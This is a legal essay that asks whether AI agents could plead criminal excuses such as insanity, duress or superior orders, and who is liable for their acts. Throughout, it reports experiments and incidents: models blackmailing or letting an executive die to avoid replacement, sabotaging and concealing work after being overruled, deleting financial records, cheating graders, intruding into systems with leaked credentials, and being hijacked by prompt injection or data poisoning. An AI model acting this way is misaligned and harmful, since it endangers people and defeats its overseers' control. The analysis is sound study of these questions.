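### Infancy, insanity and intoxication

A mistaken agent has the ability to get things right but fails to use it successfully, whereas an agent that pleads incapacity claims that the ability was missing or impaired.

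**Infancy** would be the plea of an immature system. Hallevy notes that most AI systems can already distinguish what is permitted from what is forbidden, which is roughly what a common-law prosecutor had to prove about a child between seven and fourteen. Italy and Germany instead draw the line by age alone and hold no one under fourteen criminally responsible. Age cannot serve the same purpose for software, because newer models are usually more capable than older ones.

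A legislature would have to define immaturity differently, perhaps by whether the developer had finished training and testing the system. That definition would help some of OpenAI's agents, which began leaving each other notes while still in training. But the plea would be difficult for the agent that described its use of a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized", because a prosecutor in an old infancy case could have used a similar statement as evidence that the child knew the act was wrong.

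Giannini nevertheless finds infancy a better analogy than insanity. The criminal courts often pass children to another branch of the law, and an adult who helps a child to commit a crime can still be guilty. The analogy is weaker on who counts as the adult, because a child usually has one or two obvious people in charge, whereas large teams, often spread over several organisations, build AI systems.

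A system would plead **insanity** if a malfunction prevented it from telling right from wrong. The M'Naghten test requires a defect of reason from "disease of the mind", and Giannini considers what might count as a disease in software. One candidate is a virus. If a virus had caused the factory robot to mistake a head for a component, the robot might plead insanity as well as mistake. Another is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false examples in the training data. A model that has seen enough pictures of dogs with a small white box in the corner may classify any picture with such a box as a dog, but work normally on other pictures.

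Giannini doubts that the insanity defence fits, because it assumes a defendant who was once sane, and a system with a fault from its training never had a healthy state to lose. This objection may put too much weight on the history of the illness. The M'Naghten and Model Penal Code tests both depend on the defendant's condition at the time of the act, and neither requires him ever to have been sane.

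The defence would have more trouble with the Code's rule that a tendency to commit crimes is not in itself a mental disease. It would need evidence of a defect apart from the misconduct, such as a planted trigger or a corrupted file. A general readiness to cheat to finish a task probably would not qualify, even if investigators traced it to training that rewarded cheating, because a bad upbringing does not make a human defendant insane.

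Many agents also seem to know the rules but give them too little weight. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor have compared AI systems with what philosophers call a partial psychopath, someone who cannot grasp why an act is morally wrong but can foresee its consequences, including punishment, and plan accordingly. Giannini reports a view that this is enough for criminal responsibility. An excuse is more arguable under the Code, which also excuses a person who lacks substantial capacity to conform his conduct to the law. An agent that states a rule correctly and then breaks it might rely on that clause, but it would have to show that it could not have stopped. Other agents' refusal to take part in the Hugging Face intrusion is evidence against that claim, at least where they were copies of the same model.

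A separate insanity plea may be unnecessary. *An End to Insanity* proposes abolishing it for human beings and considering mental disorder only where the ordinary rules on mens rea, self-defence and duress make it relevant. On that approach, the robot with the virus has simply made a mistake about a head, and the virus matters only as evidence that the mistake was honest.

**Intoxication** resembles infection by malware, since something from outside temporarily disturbs a system that otherwise works properly. The same virus could therefore support a plea of either insanity or intoxication. Under the Code, a successful insanity plea leads to custody, but involuntary intoxication does not, presumably because the effect wears off. Malware does not wear off by itself, so the insanity rules would be the safer model until somebody removes it.

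How the intoxication came about also matters. States that recognise intoxication as a defence commonly deny it to people who became intoxicated voluntarily, according to the commentary on the United States Institute of Peace's model criminal code. An agent that downloaded an unknown program against its instructions would be like a person who chose to drink.

### When the developer caused the incapacity

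An AI agent does not choose its training data or decide which safeguards its developer switches off. If the developer caused the agent's incapacity, the agent is like a guest whose host has spiked his drink, and on the logic of the defence its excuse is about as strong as it could be. But the excuse does not extend to the developer. If the developer caused the incapacity so that the agent would commit a crime, the case fits Hallevy's model of perpetration via another. A developer who was merely careless would still face whatever liability the law attaches to carelessness.

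Allowing the plea would give the developer an interest in proving that it had built a defective system, because the agent cannot hire its own lawyer and the developer would probably pay for the defence, and perhaps for any fine. A legislature that allowed the plea would need to ensure that whatever the developer proved in the agent's case could be used against the developer in its own case. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that California's AB 316 already denies a related standalone defence, that the system acted autonomously, to anyone who developed, modified or used the system.

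### Threats of shutdown and the defence of duress

A defendant who pleads duress knew what he was doing but claims that a threat left him no fair choice. For an AI agent, the closest thing to a threat would be shutdown or replacement. In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on how models respond to that prospect, and Salib (2025) examined those experiments from a lawyer's point of view in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*.

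Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each ran as an email agent at a fictional company, with access to the company's messages and usually with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. In one scenario, the agent learned from the messages that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it and was having an affair. Five leading models from five companies threatened to expose him in 79% to 96% of runs. In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the agent could cancel the emergency alert. The models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs.

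The threat of replacement clearly made a difference, since none of the models blackmailed anyone without it. Many resorted to blackmail even when the replacement would have had the same goals, which suggests that they were not only protecting their assigned task. GPT-4.5 wrote of an "explicit imminent threat of termination to my existence" before drafting its blackmail message. Salib concludes that these acts were purposeful and not errors, at least in the sense that purpose best explains the behaviour. That would rule out a plea of mistake and leave duress as the obvious alternative.

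But the scenarios do not match the legal definition of duress, in which someone demands that the defendant commit a crime and threatens him if he refuses. Kyle planned to switch off a piece of software but demanded nothing, and the agent thought of the blackmail on its own. A human defendant in that position would have to argue self-defence or necessity, and neither allows a person to let an innocent man suffocate to keep his own position. Duress also requires unlawful force against a person, and Kyle's plan was lawful because a company may replace its software. Replacement looks more like losing a job, which does not count as duress under the Code.

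A case would be closer to duress if a hacker took control of an agent's servers and threatened to delete the agent unless it handed over its users' passwords. The hacker would be making a demand and an unlawful threat, but the threat would still be to property unless the law first recognised the agent as a person whom force could injure.

The agent would then have to show that "a person of reasonable firmness" would have given in. It could point to other models from 2025, nearly all of which gave in to a threat of replacement. The plea would be weaker if the agent were compared with people, because a person might lie to keep a job, but few would let a colleague die for it. Training can also easily change how often a model gives in. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on similar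 dilemmas. A standard of firmness based on models would therefore depend largely on what developers have done, whereas the standard for human defendants is fixed and outside anybody's control.

Kutasov and colleagues also explain the original behaviour in a way that makes duress less plausible. The safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tool use. When given an agent's task unlike those chats, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as it expected such stories to go, drawing on ideas about AI characters that it had probably learned from science fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the model was closer to playing a part than to giving in to pressure.

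Another of Anthropic's experiments supports the same conclusion. A model received a request for confidential plans from an apparent competitor whose aims matched its assigned goal better than its employer's did. The researchers made clear that refusing would not lead to punishment or replacement. All 16 models leaked documents, at rates ranging from 4% to 100% of runs. Duress cannot excuse an agent that would have done much the same without a threat.

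The experiments are limited evidence of how agents behave at work. Anthropic deliberately left the models few alternatives, for instance by including messages in which colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. Some models may have suspected a test, although those that said so misbehaved less. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). That purpose explains why the scenarios are so melodramatic, but it does not make the results false.

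The follow-up by Lynch and colleagues in 2026 covered 14 newer models and moved away from blackmail. In one scenario, run 20 times with each of 12 models, human colleagues at an AI laboratory had overruled an agent's ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Most of the other models that interfered told the team. The agent faced no threat in this scenario, so if it sabotaged the work it would have to plead conscience, which criminal law does not generally accept as an excuse. The researchers warn that they were searching for failures and had adjusted the scenario to particular models, and that 20 runs are too few to rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test.

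### Hidden instructions and superior orders

An agent that reads web pages and emails may come across text that an outsider has planted to redirect it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, an agent booking a hotel might read a planted instruction to send the user's card details to another address.

A hijacked agent is mistaken about who is giving the instruction, or about whether that person has the authority to give it. It is not under duress, even though someone else is directing it. A person under duress understands the situation and gives in because of a threat, and the hijacked agent faces no threat. Its position is like that of a bank clerk who transfers money after a convincing call from someone posing as her manager. She lacks the intent for theft, and the caller is guilty of stealing through an innocent agent.

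The same distinction between honest and reasonable belief then applies. An agent that mistook a skilful forgery for its user's request has a stronger claim of mistake than one that obeyed a line of white text at the bottom of a restaurant menu. If the agent correctly identified the text as a stranger's and followed it anyway, it could not plead mistake. It could plead duress only if the planted text contained a threat and the agent complied because of it.

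Military law has an excuse that more closely fits a system trained to follow instructions. A soldier may face a court martial for disobeying an order, or trial for a crime if the order was unlawful and the soldier obeyed it. The statute of the International Criminal Court therefore excuses a subordinate who had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, provided it was not manifestly so. American military courts apply a similar test. Lieutenant William Calley, who took part in the massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968, argued that he had been following orders. The court convicted him after the jury considered whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that such orders were unlawful.

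The excuse does not depend on fear, so it is closer to mistake of law than to duress. It could help an agent whose developer, deployer or user had told it to do something that looked legitimate. It would not help with prompt injection, because text planted by a stranger is not an order from a superior, although an agent might reasonably take it for one. It also would not help the OpenAI agent that resumed its attack when another agent posted "GO", because the other agent had no authority over it, let alone over Hugging Face.

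A fraud scenario from Lynch and colleagues shows how the rule might work with a real superior. GPT-5.5 acted as an assistant to the founder of a fictional company that was closing down. On his instructions, it sent investors a figure for their final payout. It later drafted a reply to a suspicious investor. It also removed the record of a $35,000 transfer to the founder from a spreadsheet, after he told it that the entry was an outdated planning exercise. When he asked it to rewrite old board minutes so that they appeared to approve the payment, it refused.

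The request about the minutes was manifestly improper, and GPT-5.5 treated it that way. Its case for deleting the transfer is weaker than the founder's explanation suggests, because it had already seen the company lawyer's instruction not to send the investors any figure without her approval. In a similar run, the same model noticed that the payout was too low and refused to send the notice. The model could therefore recognise the problem, and a court applying the military test would probably expect the agent to have done so.

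The comparison with soldiers also has a limit. Soldiers have an excuse for obeying orders because armies punish disobedience and cannot function if every soldier checks the legality of every order. Ordinary employees, who can resign, do not have this excuse. Developers generally want their models to refuse criminal requests, and a broad excuse for obedience would reward building models that comply.

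### What a successful excuse would change

A human defendant pleads an excuse mainly to avoid prison or a fine. An AI agent would have less to gain, because much the same would happen to it whether or not its plea succeeded. Hallevy, as Giannini summarises him, thinks that retribution and deterrence are useless against machines. He considers the relevant purposes of punishment to be rehabilitation, by correcting how the system learns, and incapacitation, by taking it out of use if correction fails.

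The possible punishments Hu lists are destroying the robot, rewriting its moral algorithms, preventing its use, and taking a fine from an insurance fund. She compares the rewriting to a hospital order, which a court might impose on a defendant it had excused as insane. A conviction would therefore differ little from an acquittal, because either could lead to the same retraining and produce the same model.

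An excuse would still remove the fine and the public condemnation that Hu regards as a main purpose of the trial, but it would not reduce the danger. A person acquitted because of an honest mistake can go home, since the law assumes that he will usually have learned from it. A model, however, may be running in thousands of copies, any of which could make the same mistake given the same evidence. The authorities would therefore have good reason to insist on retraining or withdrawal after a plea of mistake or duress, as well as after one of insanity. They would not need a criminal trial to do so. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Giannini cites, points out that a regulator can recall a product or revoke a licence without treating the AI system as a person. OpenAI withdrew its main model within days of linking it to the Hugging Face attack, before any court had considered the matter.

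After an insanity verdict, the court must decide when the defendant is safe to release, and retrained models would raise the same question. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest the answer depends on the kind of retraining. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations like those in the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with a small fraction of the data, and gave better results on a broader assessment of its behaviour. A model retrained on situations like those in the test could pass it and still misbehave elsewhere, so a court or regulator would have to examine the model in different situations.

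## The view that excuses do not fit AI agents

A court needs to consider an excuse only if it might otherwise blame the defendant. Hallevy would let courts blame any machine that satisfies the definition of a crime, so he also has to allow it defences. Some of his critics deny that a machine can be blameworthy, or that it has anything to lose if a court ignores its excuse. Others think the discussion draws attention away from the people who built and ran the system.

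### The eligibility challenge

The getaway driver can have an excuse because he is normally able to understand and obey the law. If AI systems are more like the three-year-old shoplifter, they are exempt from blame, and there is no point in asking whether a particular agent was mistaken or threatened.

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, call this objection the eligibility challenge and distinguish a narrow version from a broad one. The narrow version denies an element of the offence, on the ground that a machine has no mental states and so a prosecutor can never prove the intent, knowledge or recklessness that most crimes require. On the broad version, a machine cannot weigh reasons for and against what it does, so it is incapable of the culpability that criminal law exists to condemn. The law already recognises this kind of incapacity in the defences of infancy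 and insanity.

Abbott and Sarch focus mainly on what they call Hard AI Crime, in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person is criminally culpable. They imagine a program that buys supplies for new Harvard students. It unforeseeably learns from students' online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material on the dark web, and students die. Everyone who built, bought or used the program had taken reasonable care.

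They offer three answers to the challenge. One is to **impute a person's state of mind** to the machine, as courts already do with companies. If an employee commits a crime within the scope of her job and for the company's benefit, the court can treat her intention as the company's. It could likewise treat a developer's or user's intention as the AI system's. But this works only when there is a guilty person, whom a prosecutor could simply charge, and there is no such person in the Harvard case.

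Another answer is strict liability, in which a legislature creates crimes that AI systems can commit without any particular state of mind. The usual objection to such crimes is that they condemn innocent people, but this matters less if the defendant is a machine with no interests to protect. However, even a strict liability crime requires a voluntary act, which lawyers usually take to mean a movement guided by conscious thought. Abbott and Sarch suggest getting round this requirement by placing AI systems under a duty to avoid certain harms and punishing the failure to do so. They concede that convictions without fault might weaken the public condemnation that was supposed to be a benefit of punishing AI.

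The most speculative answer is to **define mens rea by function**. It relies on a theory that people are culpable when their conduct shows too little regard for the interests the law protects. A company that learns its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on shows this lack of regard, whatever its employees feel. An AI system able to take people's interests into account could show it too. A court would decide whether a self-driving car hit a pedestrian on purpose by asking whether the car was adjusting its course to make the collision more likely. It would decide whether a system knew a fact by asking whether the system affirmed the fact when questioned, relied on it in its plans, and changed those plans on learning that it was false.

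The choice between these answers would determine whether the machine's excuses count. Under strict liability, an honest mistake about the facts would normally be irrelevant. The functional approach leaves room for excuses, because Abbott and Sarch treat a crime as proof of insufficient regard only if the defendant has no defence. It is also easier to apply now than in 2019. The OpenAI agent that used a leaked credential despite doubting its right to do so at least appears to have weighed reasons, which is impossible according to the broad version of the challenge.

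Abbott and Sarch nevertheless reject punishing AI, because they think other measures could achieve the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. Convicting a machine might deter developers and owners, and would express society's disapproval. But a legislature would first have to make AI systems legal persons. Even if it gave them only duties, Abbott and Sarch fear that rights would gradually follow ("rights creep"), and they cite American companies, which have gained rights to political speech and religious belief. Trials might also encourage people to think of machines as human and trust them too much. And proving a machine's state of mind could require long and expensive expert evidence.

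They prefer to make a human being or company answerable as the system's "Responsible Person". For a commercial product this would be the manufacturer or supplier, and otherwise the owner, the developer or the user, in that order. The Responsible Person would have a legal duty to supervise the system, and would commit a crime by breaching that duty negligently or recklessly. A milder version would impose only civil liability. In both versions, the ordinary law of excuses would already apply to the defendant.

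In 2019 Abbott and Sarch could find no high-profile example of a Hard AI Crime, and they accepted that the balance might change if such crimes became common. The Hugging Face intrusion is high-profile, but whether it counts as a Hard AI Crime depends on whether anyone at OpenAI was criminally culpable, which investigators are still trying to establish.

### Whether a machine needs protection

On Hart's theory, excuses protect people's ability to plan their lives. An AI agent has no such life to plan, so it is hard to see whom a court would wrong by refusing to hear its excuse. Abbott and Sarch accept this point about the AI systems of their time, which they regard as neither conscious nor able to have interests in the full sense. They think the rule against punishing anyone more than they deserve does not protect such systems. This would be different, they add, if an AI system could feel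 pleasure and pain, as many animals can.

One response is that something can have interests without feeling anything. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that things can be good or bad for a plant because of the way its species lives and reproduces. Abbott and Sarch consider whether shutdown could be bad for an AI system in a similar sense, since it too has functions to perform. They also cite Joel Feinberg's opposing argument that real interests require desires and beliefs. Even if Foot is right, such an interest is a weak basis for a right to a fair trial, since trees have interests of this kind and nobody would give them that right.

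A more ambitious response concerns future systems. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that some sufficiently advanced and distinct AI systems may eventually need to count as legal subjects rather than objects. They distinguish the personhood that the law creates for companies from the personhood it recognises in humans because of what they are. An AI system with the second kind would have as good a claim to excuses as a human. But the argument covers only some systems, and an agent running in thousands of interchangeable copies is unlikely to count as a distinct individual.

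The best reply is that punishing an AI system also affects the people who use or own it, whatever the system itself is like. A hospital that relied on a model would suffer if a court ordered the model destroyed, and it would suffer for nothing if the model had made a reasonable mistake that any replacement would also have made. Abbott and Sarch point out that most punishment harms innocent people, such as a prisoner's children, and they recommend narrower measures such as reprogramming. The risk of harming these people gives courts a reason to find out why a system acted as it did before deciding what to do with it, although a regulator could also do this.

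### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape liability by using AI, because much of the law requires an intention and, in their view, current AI systems have none of the human kind. They propose that courts presume an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require a human defendant to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they propose that liability depend instead on whether the people who designed, maintained and used the system acted reasonably.

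Suppose someone asks a chatbot what crimes a neighbour has committed, and it invents a list. If a journalist published such a list about a public figure, a court would ask whether the journalist knew it was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. Ayres and Balkin think this question makes no sense for a chatbot. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care over its training data, filters and testing. Their general rule is that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

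Under this approach, a machine would have almost no excuses, because an honest but unreasonable mistake does not meet a standard of reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin defend this stricter treatment by arguing that the law considers a defendant's state of mind to protect people's liberty, and that programs have no such liberty to lose. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the speaker understood that the statements were threatening. Without that requirement, people unsure what counted as a threat might avoid saying things they had a right to say.

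But the defendants would still be people and companies. A programmer facing prison has the same interest in a subjective test as anyone else, and a developer worried about liability may train its model to refuse lawful requests. Ayres and Balkin work out their proposal for defamation and copyright, where liability usually means paying money. Extending it to serious crimes would mean convicting people for carelessness where the law now requires knowledge or purpose.

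Gervais and Nay object to the premise that AI systems have no intentions, which they call "metaphysical denial". In one of their experiments, AI agents negotiated contracts with each other in 100 sessions. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints to get better terms, although nobody had told them to bluff. The evidence is modest because an AI coding tool designed and ran most of the experiment, but a court would readily call the same behaviour intentional in a human negotiator.

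The disagreement matters less than it first appears, because both pairs of authors would hold people and companies responsible for what their agents do. Ayres and Balkin are willing to ascribe intentions to AI systems as a legal device, and Gervais and Nay do not want to punish machines. The difference would affect an excuse only if a court let someone rebut the presumed intention by showing that the agent had been mistaken.

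### The objection to "rogue" agents

Nguyen and colleagues think that investigators can help a company by choosing the wrong words. An investigator who starts by asking why an agent "went rogue" is likely to describe a machine that behaved in a strange and surprising way, which is the account the company needs to show that it was not careless. If she asks instead who loosened the rules, who saw the alerts and who decided to resume the tests, she may find an ordinary failure of management.

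Nguyen and colleagues propose the term "AI model hazards" for failures of technical and operational safeguards, and argue that nothing shows the agents were beyond OpenAI's control. They also note that the outside review by METR and Redwood Research did not assess how well the safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had investigated. The most independent evidence about the incident is therefore mostly about the agents' behaviour, which Nguyen and colleagues do not want investigators to begin with.

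California's rule against blaming an AI system's autonomy does not fully answer the objection. A company can still argue that it could not have foreseen what happened, and describing agents as "rogue" makes that argument sound more plausible.

However, evidence about behaviour can also hurt the company. The finding that OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the cheating links the agents' conduct to the company's own. A developer that describes its own model as misaligned will find it harder to claim surprise the next time. Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they describe a model's outputs as simply the result of human decisions, because the same management decisions produced agents that attacked Hugging Face and agents that refused to. OpenAI can still be responsible even if the agents showed initiative, just as an employer answers for employees who use their own judgement.

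### A mistake between two trading programs

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when computers deal with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program placed most of the orders on Quoine's exchange, so the supply of orders gradually dried up. The exchange's software then wrongly flagged two traders as possibly unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

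The best price on offer came from B2C2, another trading company, whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when there were too few orders to calculate a proper price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the traders had made a fundamental mistake. In Singapore, such a mistake makes a contract void if the other side knew about it, and a court may set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

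Four of the five judges focused on what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known and intended. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, so it could only do what he had written it to do. The majority asked whether, when he wrote the program or at any time before the trades, he had known or ought to have known that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit such mistakes. They accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to protect his company if something unexpected happened, and had thought such trades unlikely, so they upheld the contracts. They also doubted that there had been a mistake of the relevant kind, since both programs had worked as written and the traders had only assumed that the exchange would not break down.

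Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought that anyone who saw the trades would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong, as B2C2 did the next morning when it sent Quoine an urgent email about a "major Quoine database breakdown". He would have asked what a person in Boonen's position would have known if he had been aware of the circumstances. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that parties who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

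*Quoine* was a dispute about whether contracts were binding and did not involve excuses for crimes. It is still relevant to AI agents because none of the five judges treated either program as capable of knowledge. The trial judge had been more cautious and expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, argues that if a system keeps learning after its release, its programmer may be unable to predict or explain what it does, and the other party will struggle to prove that anyone knew of the mistake. Tan therefore considers letting courts find in more circumstances that someone ought to have known of it. His definition of non-deterministic systems excludes neural networks that have stopped learning, because in theory they always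 give the same output for the same input.

Many of today's AI agents would be deterministic by that test, because their models do not change while they work. But developers usually add some randomness, and agents can behave differently from one run to the next, as Anthropic's research model did when researchers restarted it. Even a repeatable agent would not fit the majority's reasoning. The majority could use Boonen's knowledge in place of his program's because he had written the rule that set the price. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule telling agents to look for answers on Hugging Face's servers. Training can produce a fixed model without anyone choosing, or even understanding, how it will respond.

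Part of the majority's approach still works despite this difficulty. The judges required the programmer to foresee only the type of mistake, not the precise one, and they were willing to consider what the people running the program had learned since it was written. With an AI agent, that later knowledge will often be better evidence than anything the developers thought during training. At OpenAI, for example, that knowledge would include what staff saw in May and June.

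Mance's test does not depend on determinism, but it would be risky outside contract law. He wanted to undo a windfall, which takes nothing from B2C2 that it had fairly earned. A criminal court that applied the test would convict people based on what they would have known if they had been watching, and so punish them for knowledge they did not have.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Traditionally, he wrote, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does, which is fair as long as they can predict and control it. He argued that they cannot do this, even in principle, with a machine that learns from experience. Holding them responsible would then be unfair, and the machine cannot be held responsible either. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he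 thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

Excuses would help create the gap. If the agent is exempt and its developer honestly and reasonably failed to foresee the harm, the victim has nobody to blame. Alexander and colleagues explain that the law normally traces harm done by an object, such as a car or a dog, to a person, and treats the harm as an act of God if it cannot. The German criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend also believes there is a gap. According to *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (2024), he would narrow it by making companies criminally liable for their robots, but only if someone acting for the company was at least negligent. His rule would not cover the Harvard case.

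Those who doubt the gap reply that Matthias asks people to foresee too much. Gervais and Nay point out that employees often surprise their employers, and that the law has never accepted unpredictability as a complete defence for someone who delegates a task. A company that releases an agent it knows may behave unpredictably can be held responsible for that choice. Nguyen and colleagues would add that a harm may seem to be nobody's fault only because investigators have not looked at what the managers did.

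The 2026 cases mostly support the doubters. OpenAI had warnings and could have taken better precautions. Anthropic's case is closer to a true gap if neither it nor Irregular knew about the internet connection. But a misunderstanding between two firms about such a basic feature of a hacking test may well have been careless. Each published incident also makes the next one easier to foresee, so a gap that existed in 2004 may have narrowed since.

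Even a determined investigator, though, will not always find a culprit. Abbott and Sarch warn that closing every gap would mean criminalizing momentary inattention and slightly poor priorities, and letting the police search companies for evidence of them. They think a good system of criminal law should leave some harms without a guilty individual. This is less troubling if the victim can still get compensation.

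Some agents may have no identifiable person behind them. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. An AI agent can act without any such person. Abbott and Sarch's list of Responsible Persons likewise includes no one for a non-commercial system that has no owner, known developer or user. In 2019 they thought such a system would be rare, and perhaps only hypothetical.

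## Criminal liability of the people and companies behind an agent

A person who uses an AI agent to commit a crime can be guilty of it even if the agent cannot be. Criminal law developed this rule long before computers, because people have always used children, dupes and the mentally ill to commit crimes for them. The law is much less useful when nobody wanted the crime, which is what both developers say about the break-ins of 2026.

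### Committing a crime through an innocent agent

In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby did not need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The nurse had been deceived and the boy was too young to be guilty, but the mother was guilty of murder.

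To reach this result, a court first asks whether the defendant had the state of mind that the crime requires, as the mother did when she intended to kill. It then asks whether the defendant caused someone else to do the act, and whether that person was innocent because of a mistake, age, insanity or duress. If so, the court treats the act as the defendant's own and convicts her as the perpetrator. The prosecution relies on the innocent person's excuse to convict her this way, because if the nurse had known what was in the bottle and still given it to the baby, the nurse would have been a murderer and the mother her accomplice.

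The Model Penal Code applies this rule to anyone who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to commit the offence. An AI agent is not a person, but this hardly helps its user, since a court can treat the agent as a tool. The federal rule avoids this problem by covering anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if he did it himself. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, considers a user who deliberately directs an agent to break into a system. The firm expects courts to look for intent in the user and treat the agent as his instrument, so the agent's misunderstandings would not affect the user's liability.

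People can also become the innocent agents of a machine. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical errands. One listing asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a Barcelona club. If the errand were instead to deliver a parcel of drugs, a courier who didn't know what was inside would be innocent, and a user who had planned the delivery would be guilty of it through both the agent and the courier. But if the user had asked only for a lawful way to make money, and the agent had chosen the drug delivery by itself, neither the user nor the courier would have a guilty mind.

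### When nobody intended the crime

The innocent-agent doctrine attributes an act to someone who already has a guilty mind, so it does not help when nobody has one. An article on Mondaq, a website that carries commentary by lawyers, gives two examples. In the first, a struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximise its income without breaking the law, and after some months the agent starts sending the government bills with false codes. In the second, a securities firm's trading agent has learned from a copy of the federal code that predates the express ban on spoofing, which means placing bids intending to cancel them. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it extensively.

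The trading agent made a mistake of law, which would not normally excuse a human trader. But both offences require at least knowledge, and the firm did not know what its agent was doing. At worst, somebody at the hospital or the firm was negligent in training or supervising the agent.

Alston & Bird suggest that a user who gives a capable agent a vague goal might be guilty if a break-in was a sufficiently foreseeable result. This would extend the law considerably. Foreseeability is evidence of what a person knew, since people usually notice the obvious, but it does not replace the requirement of knowledge.

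A developer whose customer uses an agent for a crime is usually even less likely to be guilty. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, aiding a crime requires the purpose of helping it succeed. Prosecutors won convictions against executives of Backpage, a classified advertising site, after its staff had edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on evading the site's rules. They dropped their case against FedEx four days into its trial for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. FedEx had allegedly ignored repeated warnings, but it had treated the pharmacies like any other customer. A developer that sells the same agent to everyone looks more like FedEx than Backpage.

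### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of the federal criminal code. Five of its offences might apply to a break-in by an AI agent.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional access |
| (a)(4) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation, to further a fraud and obtain something of value | Knowing access, with intent to defraud |
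| (a)(5)(A) | Transmitting a program, code or command that damages a protected computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation and causing damage | Intentional access and reckless damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intentional access, with no fault required for the damage |

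In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet is a "protected computer". "Damage" means impairing data or a system, or making either unavailable, so merely copying a file does not count.

The agents' conduct fits (a)(2) best. OpenAI's agents copied private code from Hugging Face, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database, and Anthropic's research model used credentials from a page that another company had left exposed. A person who did any of this deliberately would risk serious criminal penalties. But nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic meant the agents to enter those systems.

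The intent to defraud that (a)(4) requires is even harder to find. OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to fool OpenAI's own grader, although their use of other people's credentials looks like deception.

Under **(a)(5)(A)**, a human defendant must have knowingly sent the code and intended the damage. The offence does not require the defendant to access anything, which suits the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, but Anthropic's staff discovered the package only when they reviewed the test records in July. The remaining offences, **(a)(5)(B)** and **(a)(5)(C)**, require less fault about the damage but do require intentional access.

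A personal blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, concludes that "There is nobody to charge". It slightly overstates the case by treating intentional access as part of every relevant offence, since (a)(5)(A) requires intentional damage instead. The post also rejects an argument it attributes to the legal news site Above the Law, that the models' own purpose satisfies the statute, because this would in effect make the model a person.

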